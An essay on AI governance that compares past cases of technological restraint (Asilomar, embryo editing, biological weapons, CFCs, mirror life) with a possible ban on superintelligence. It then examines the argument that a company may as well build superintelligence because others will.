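In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

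As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules. The rules required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

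Researchers broke the rules at least once. In 1977 a group in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the agency had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. By then the original fears looked exaggerated, and the agency soon began to relax its rules. Insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

American institutions that take the agency's money for this research must still follow its rules. In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar to discuss newer dangers. People often cite the first meeting as a model for AI. It is a good model for doing risky work more carefully, but almost nobody there wanted to give the work up.

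### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. The editing tool CRISPR, which scientists introduced in 2012, made this far easier. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

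In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The girls had little need for the editing because doctors could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his children. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus. A third child was later born from an edited embryo. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

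The public learned about the twins because a journalist found He Jiankui's trial in a public register and He then announced the births himself. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and hadn't reported him. No further case is publicly known, but somebody who wanted no publicity might have gone undetected.

A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Grace finds this striking because genetic modification could make a country more competitive, yet countries held back without any explicit agreement. But the advantage would take at least twenty years to appear, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on through embryo screening.

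The restraint on embryo editing is now weakening. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work towards doing it safely. Preventive had raised about $30 million, some of it from Sam Altman. The same year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons and now has nearly 190 members. Most governments gave up little by joining, because germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own soldiers, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

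The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that Soviet officials had never believed the Americans had ended their own programme.

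The convention does not provide for inspections. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance, but the convention still has no inspectorate. The United States says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

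AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts biological weapons among the technologies with the strongest treaties and taboos, and acknowledges that the Soviet programme is a problem for the example. Both points are fair. No country now admits to having biological weapons, which makes it harder to train troops to use them or to threaten anyone with them. But the treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, one of the two countries whose restraint mattered most.

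### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the warning for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only reduced production.

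DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search when limits looked likely again, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. So governments acted before perfect substitutes existed, and the prospect of a ban helped create them. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and other countries did so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

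Scientists discovered the best-known breach by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make foam. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The Antarctic ozone hole in 2025 was among the smallest since the early 1990s, and scientists expect the hole to close by about 2066.

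### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so such a bacterium might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to do so is at least a decade away.

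In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some were giving up their own ambitions to do so, as the group included recipients of a $3 million American grant from 2019 for work towards mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis changed their minds.

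No group is now known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, July 2026). The article also quotes a dissenter, the biochemist David Perrin, who thinks immune systems might well respond and several common antibiotics would work. Scientists also disagree about whether to make a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

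Holding back on mirror bacteria has meant giving up little so far, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without them and WHO sees few other benefits. The scientists' warning also has no legal force, and we won't know whether people will heed it until somebody is able to build a mirror bacterium. Even so, people who expected to build one stopped before any existed. The race argument's premises give no reason to expect that where the benefits are small.

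### Five conditions for restraint

The cases differ on five conditions that might explain why people held back.

| | Private gain | Substitutes | Visibility of cheating | Capable actors | Agreement about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Small at first, large later | Safer versions of the same experiments | Fair, since scientists publish | A small group of laboratories | Harm uncertain, wide support for caution |
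| **Heritable genome editing** | Uncertain and slow | Embryo screening for most couples | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | Wide on safety, less on principle |
| **Biological weapons** | Low for most armies | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very low | Dozens of states | Very wide |
| **CFCs** | Moderate | Good within a few years | High, from air samples | A few dozen producers | Strong by the late 1980s |
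| **Mirror life** | Small | Chemical synthesis | Probably low | None yet | Wide, with some dissent |
| **Superintelligence** | Enormous if people can control it | Existing and specialised AI for many uses | High for large data centres, low for research | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Disputed |

In most of these cases, restraint went together with low private gain and good substitutes. The Montreal Protocol was the most complete success, and outsiders could also detect cheating. The worst violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, where almost everyone agreed about the harm but outsiders had no way to see inside a laboratory.

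Superintelligence is easier to hold back because few actors are capable of building it and, for now, their work is visible. AI Impacts adds that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it typically doesn't just move abroad. Preventing an invention is therefore easier than preventing others from copying it. AI may be less tied to one place because its researchers can work remotely, but they still need chips.

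The disagreement about harm is a bigger problem. Scientists could measure the ozone hole, but nobody can measure how likely a future system is to escape control. Accidents may do more to change minds. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. It also warns that public reactions are hard to steer. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all.

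A few individuals can also break a taboo. Hardly anyone published on geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen wrote in favour of studying it. Within two years the number of papers a year had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo on AI research could work, because so many people have already built careers in it.

### Whether the prize is too large

None of these technologies was expected to bring anything like the wealth or power that people expect from superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, want governments to be able to halt AI development on demand, yet they list slower benefits as one of the drawbacks. An AI company could also collect its gains more easily than a vaccine maker or the builder of a nuclear plant. If restraint has worked mainly where there was little to lose,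 its record is weak evidence that it would work for a technology that might double the size of the economy.

Borretti replies that rich countries already regulate valuable things out of existence. He calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", which is wrong, since more than 400 reactors are running. He also argues that nobody profits from an AI system that takes control from its owners, so how much the technology could be worth matters less than what its builder can expect to gain.

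Grace illustrates this with a simple game that becomes a trust dilemma when the danger is high enough. With her made-up numbers, a country that builds alone gains 9 units if there is no risk of disaster but loses 1 if the risk is 50%, even though the prize for success is the same.

This answers the objection only for people who think the danger is high, and it leaves out the money companies can make along the way. A half-finished mirror bacterium is worth nothing to its maker, but each new AI model earns revenue. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop companies while their models still looked profitable and fairly safe.

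The scientists debating mirror ribosomes have the same problem. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don’t want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would then be dangerous. He would draw it earlier, while still permitting as many useful molecules as possible. Drawing the line that early for AI would mean giving up far more benefits.

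### How long restraint lasts

Delay and confinement are common among these technologies, but giving one up permanently is rare. The pause before Asilomar lasted months. The restraint on edited babies is about ten years old and already has one known breach, and the restraint on mirror life is less than two years old. CFCs come closest to having been given up for good, largely because their replacements work well enough that few people want CFCs back. AI Impacts says that most of its evidence is for pauses of about fifty years, which is useful for judging a hundred-year pause but not a thousand-year one.

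The same essay reports that Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, conceded in 2023 that ordinary institutions might hold AI research back for fifty years by adding one regulation after another. But he argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last any longer, because any institution survives only if each new generation thinks it worth keeping. Even on Barnett's view, a feasible agreement could delay superintelligence for a long time, which is enough to make the collective claim false.

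The main danger to such an agreement is secret violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than fifteen years under a treaty without inspectors. A large data centre is harder to disguise than a vaccine factory, but that helps only until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run such models, and that it would cost far less never to train them.

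## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies building it

While there is no ban, a company that would rather nobody built superintelligence still has to decide what to do. Suppose the unilateral claim is true, so the company can't prevent superintelligence by abstaining. Many people in the industry go further and conclude that the company may as well build it, or even that it should. That conclusion needs more premises:

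1. If the company abstained, nothing would change, because others would do the same work.
2. The company would build superintelligence more safely than they would.
3. By taking part, it would gain influence over how they build it.

If abstaining changes nothing, building does neither harm nor good. That could make it permissible for a company to build, but not obligatory. Anyone who thinks the company should build has to appeal to its greater care or its influence, and either would mean that its participation makes a difference. A company with enough influence to make superintelligence safer could probably also make it arrive sooner.

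### Whether abstaining changes nothing

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist would prefer his country to do no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that a hired killer could use the same excuse.

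Glover still takes the argument seriously. He judges acts by their total results, and Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, on this view, an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He also rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because acting on it can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone because the world would be better if everyone disarmed, and then be destroyed.

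Glover himself replies that people often overlook some of the difference they make. He imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, so each clearly harms someone. A week later they return and each takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has done no harm, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it.

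How soon superintelligence is built and how much safety research comes first are matters of degree, unlike whether it is built at all. Five companies could together bring it forward by years even if none of them could prevent it alone. An AI company also differs from the scientist, who would be filling a vacancy. If he refuses the job, the laboratory hires another chemist and employs as many people as before. A new AI company adds to the total amount of work on AI because the existing companies carry on.

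An individual researcher is more like Glover's scientist. How much a refusal matters depends on how soon and how well someone else would do the same work. When Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, it evidently didn't expect the next candidate to be as good.

Refusing can also have side effects. Glover's scientist could instead do useful work that the person who takes the job might never have done. His refusal slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can protest against it without looking like a hypocrite. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't delay the bomb, but he then campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

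These side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and little chance of other work, and accepts that he might do better to take the job. This exception fits a junior engineer better than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company has a better argument for staying open, which is that if it closed, many of its researchers would probably join its rivals and speed them up. Closing might delay superintelligence by only a few weeks or months.

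Some people would refuse to take part whatever the results. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks the principle can let them avoid complicity while other people are harmed. If joining an AI company really would make a catastrophe less likely, that criticism would apply to someone who refused for no other reason than to avoid complicity.

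### Five developers who are all right

Suppose five developers would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and each values that outcome at 10. If anyone builds it, a developer that took part gets 4 and one that didn't gets 1. Each expects the other four to build it, so each builds it too, because 4 is better than 1.

All five have correctly predicted what the others will do, but only because they all made the same prediction. If each had expected the others to stop, each would have preferred 10 to 4 and stopped, and those predictions would have been correct too. No developer could have prevented superintelligence by withdrawing alone, but superintelligence was not inevitable, because the five together could have prevented it.

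It would be hard for them to change course, because a developer gains by stopping only if all the others stop as well. If *p* is the chance that they all do, stopping is worth

10*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is more than 4 when *p* is above one-third. With a single rival, a developer needs to be only 33% confident that the rival will stop. With four rivals that decide independently, each has to be about 76% likely to stop, because 0.76⁴ is about one-third. If even one of the five is certain to build, the others have no reason to stop.

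They could avoid much of this risk if each promised to stop only once all five had made the same promise. Then none would have to stop alone, as long as each could check that the others were keeping their promise. Anthropic made roughly this kind of offer in June, when it said it would pause if enough of its rivals did. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need a penalty for breaking the promise.

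The example doesn't fit a developer that would want superintelligence even without rivals. Amodei thinks not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, including cures for most major diseases. That may be a good reason to build it, but it would be just as good if nobody else were trying. A developer who gives this reason still has to show that the benefits justify the risks, and can't do so by pointing to what rivals are doing.

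### Joining the race to make it safer

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends on that condition, and companies like Anthropic help determine whether it is true.

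Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". In the sympathetic essay *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) takes this to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a careful company sets the norms. Amodei says he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better when it has detailed accounts of the risks.

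Amodei's best example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Some public evidence suggests that this works. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic has also kept to its policies when they caused it trouble. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how its refusal to relax its limits on military use led to a dispute over government contracts and a court case. But Dubach warns that Anthropic may not have caused its rivals to adopt similar safety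 frameworks, since they all faced the same pressure from regulators. And Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic leads others to copy its safety practices but also to race harder towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension, though he believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

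The critics' best evidence is how the leading companies began. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023. People who worried about who would build advanced AI created three more companies to compete with Google, and the founders can't all have been right that their own company was the safest.

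An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if one of the existing developers builds it first. Suppose also that a more careful company has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, and would cut the risk to 10% if it did.

| What the careful company does | Risk if it finishes first | Risk if a rival does | Overall risk |
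|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Joins, with no effect on rivals | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Joins and speeds everyone up, which adds 3 points | 13% | 23% | 21% |
| Also improves its rivals' practices, which removes 4 points from their risk | 13% | 19% | 17.8% |

The company's own care lowers the overall risk by only 2 points, because it will probably not finish first. Whether it should join the race depends mostly on how it would affect its rivals, which is much harder to judge than its own safety work. Its own care would matter more if it were more likely to win, but then it would probably have to advance the state of the art faster.

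Mowshowitz suggests that a company could encourage better practices from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent but thinks a leader has more influence. Outsiders can't easily measure how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind. Even if joining the race made AI safer, the company wouldn't necessarily have to lead it.

### How the forecast can help to bring itself about

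On the podcast The Diary of a CEO in November 2025, former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris said that if everyone building the technology and the investors funding it believe that it is inevitable, "it co-creates the inevitability" (transcript in The Singju Post). The five developers show how this can happen among companies, but the belief also affects people outside those companies.

O'Sullivan argues that the forecast attracts investors and researchers. It can also persuade someone who might have refused to help that refusing is pointless. He adds that universities looking for industry money set up centres to study AGI, and that these centres' papers on when it will arrive give the forecast academic authority. Citizens meanwhile hear that the technology is too complicated for them and that slowing down would be irresponsible, and he thinks the result is "learned helplessness".

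Some opponents give up or join in. Harris and his host, Steven Bartlett, recalled that Musk had warned about AI for about ten years and had reportedly used a meeting with President Obama to ask for regulation. After ChatGPT appeared, they said, he decided that the race was on and he had to take part. Borretti thinks many safety organisations have conceded less openly, by predicting superhuman AI within a few years and working to make it go well without asking whether anyone should prevent it.

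Glover describes similar feedback in currencies and small political parties, and calls it a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. A party that wins more votes than expected looks less hopeless and may win more next time. If the belief that superintelligence is inevitable works like this, one company's restraint could matter more than the few weeks of delay it causes, because it makes restraint by others look more likely. But Glover notes that people usually can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

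Harris thinks the belief also makes disaster less frightening to the people who might cause it. Everyone loses in a nuclear war, which gives all sides a reason to cooperate. But someone who thinks AI will replace humanity anyway might take some pride in being the one who built it, and feel no guilt "because it was inevitable anyway". Harris bases this partly on secondhand accounts of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of what most executives think. The reasoning is still sound, because if disaster will happen whatever a developer does, fearing it gives the developer no reason to stop.

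Believing a forecast can't make it come true unless the technology works. In the 1960s researchers confidently predicted human-level AI, and governments paid for the work. The results disappointed the governments, and in the 1970s Britain and the United States cut much of the funding. Today's investors also expect results, and they could pull out quickly if progress stalled.

### Who benefits from the claim

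O'Sullivan thinks the most important question is who benefits when people believe AGI is coming, rather than whether it is. He interprets executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as "you can't stop us". He also notes that the usual forecast of five to 20 years is close enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to postpone accountability. Each company can justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival.

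The essay Keep the Future Human describes what the companies and governments hope to gain. It argues that businesses will pay far more for AI that replaces a worker than for a tool that helps one, and labour costs make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion. Military leaders want AGI before their enemies have it. The essay also says that each competitor expects it would be the best one to hold the power that superintelligence would bring.

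These interests are good reasons to check the claim independently against the evidence about chips, inspections and past agreements, but they don't make it false. Campaigners against superintelligence have interests too, since they need their donors to believe that someone can stop it.

Some people also call superintelligence inevitable because they want others to prepare for it. In his January essay, Amodei puts far more effort into remedies than into showing that nobody can stop AI. His company profits from AI, so he may have both motives. But O'Sullivan's account is a poor fit for a safety researcher who earns nothing from frontier models and warns that governments have only a few years to prepare.

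### Preparing for something people may still prevent

Calling superintelligence stoppable could also do harm. A government that had signed a treaty might stop funding safety research, and another country might then break the treaty in secret. If the public thought the problem was solved, few politicians would spend money on defences against superintelligence.

Borretti accepts that someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable is probably right to look for ways to survive it, even ones that seem unlikely to work. He objects that such people may never consider prevention, even if every way of surviving turns out to be hopeless. The remedy is to stop being certain either way, because someone who thinks superintelligence may or may not arrive has reason to work on both prevention and preparation.

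Suppose that without any new effort there is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence within 20 years, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose also that an agreement would cut the chance of it being built to 60%, and that preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe if it is built to 10%.

| | No preparation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 18% | 9% |
| **Agreement** | 12% | 6% |

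With these invented figures, preparation would still halve the risk if an agreement were already in place, and an agreement would still cut it by a third if people had already prepared. Each would be useless only if the other were certain to work. An agreement would also give people more time to prepare.

Many measures serve both purposes. Better security stops thieves from copying a dangerous model and makes a limit on training harder to evade. Outside evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises and find faults in its models. The two plans conflict most when researchers want to train a more capable system to learn how to control it. Training it might be useful preparation, but it is also a step towards the system that an agreement would be meant to prevent.
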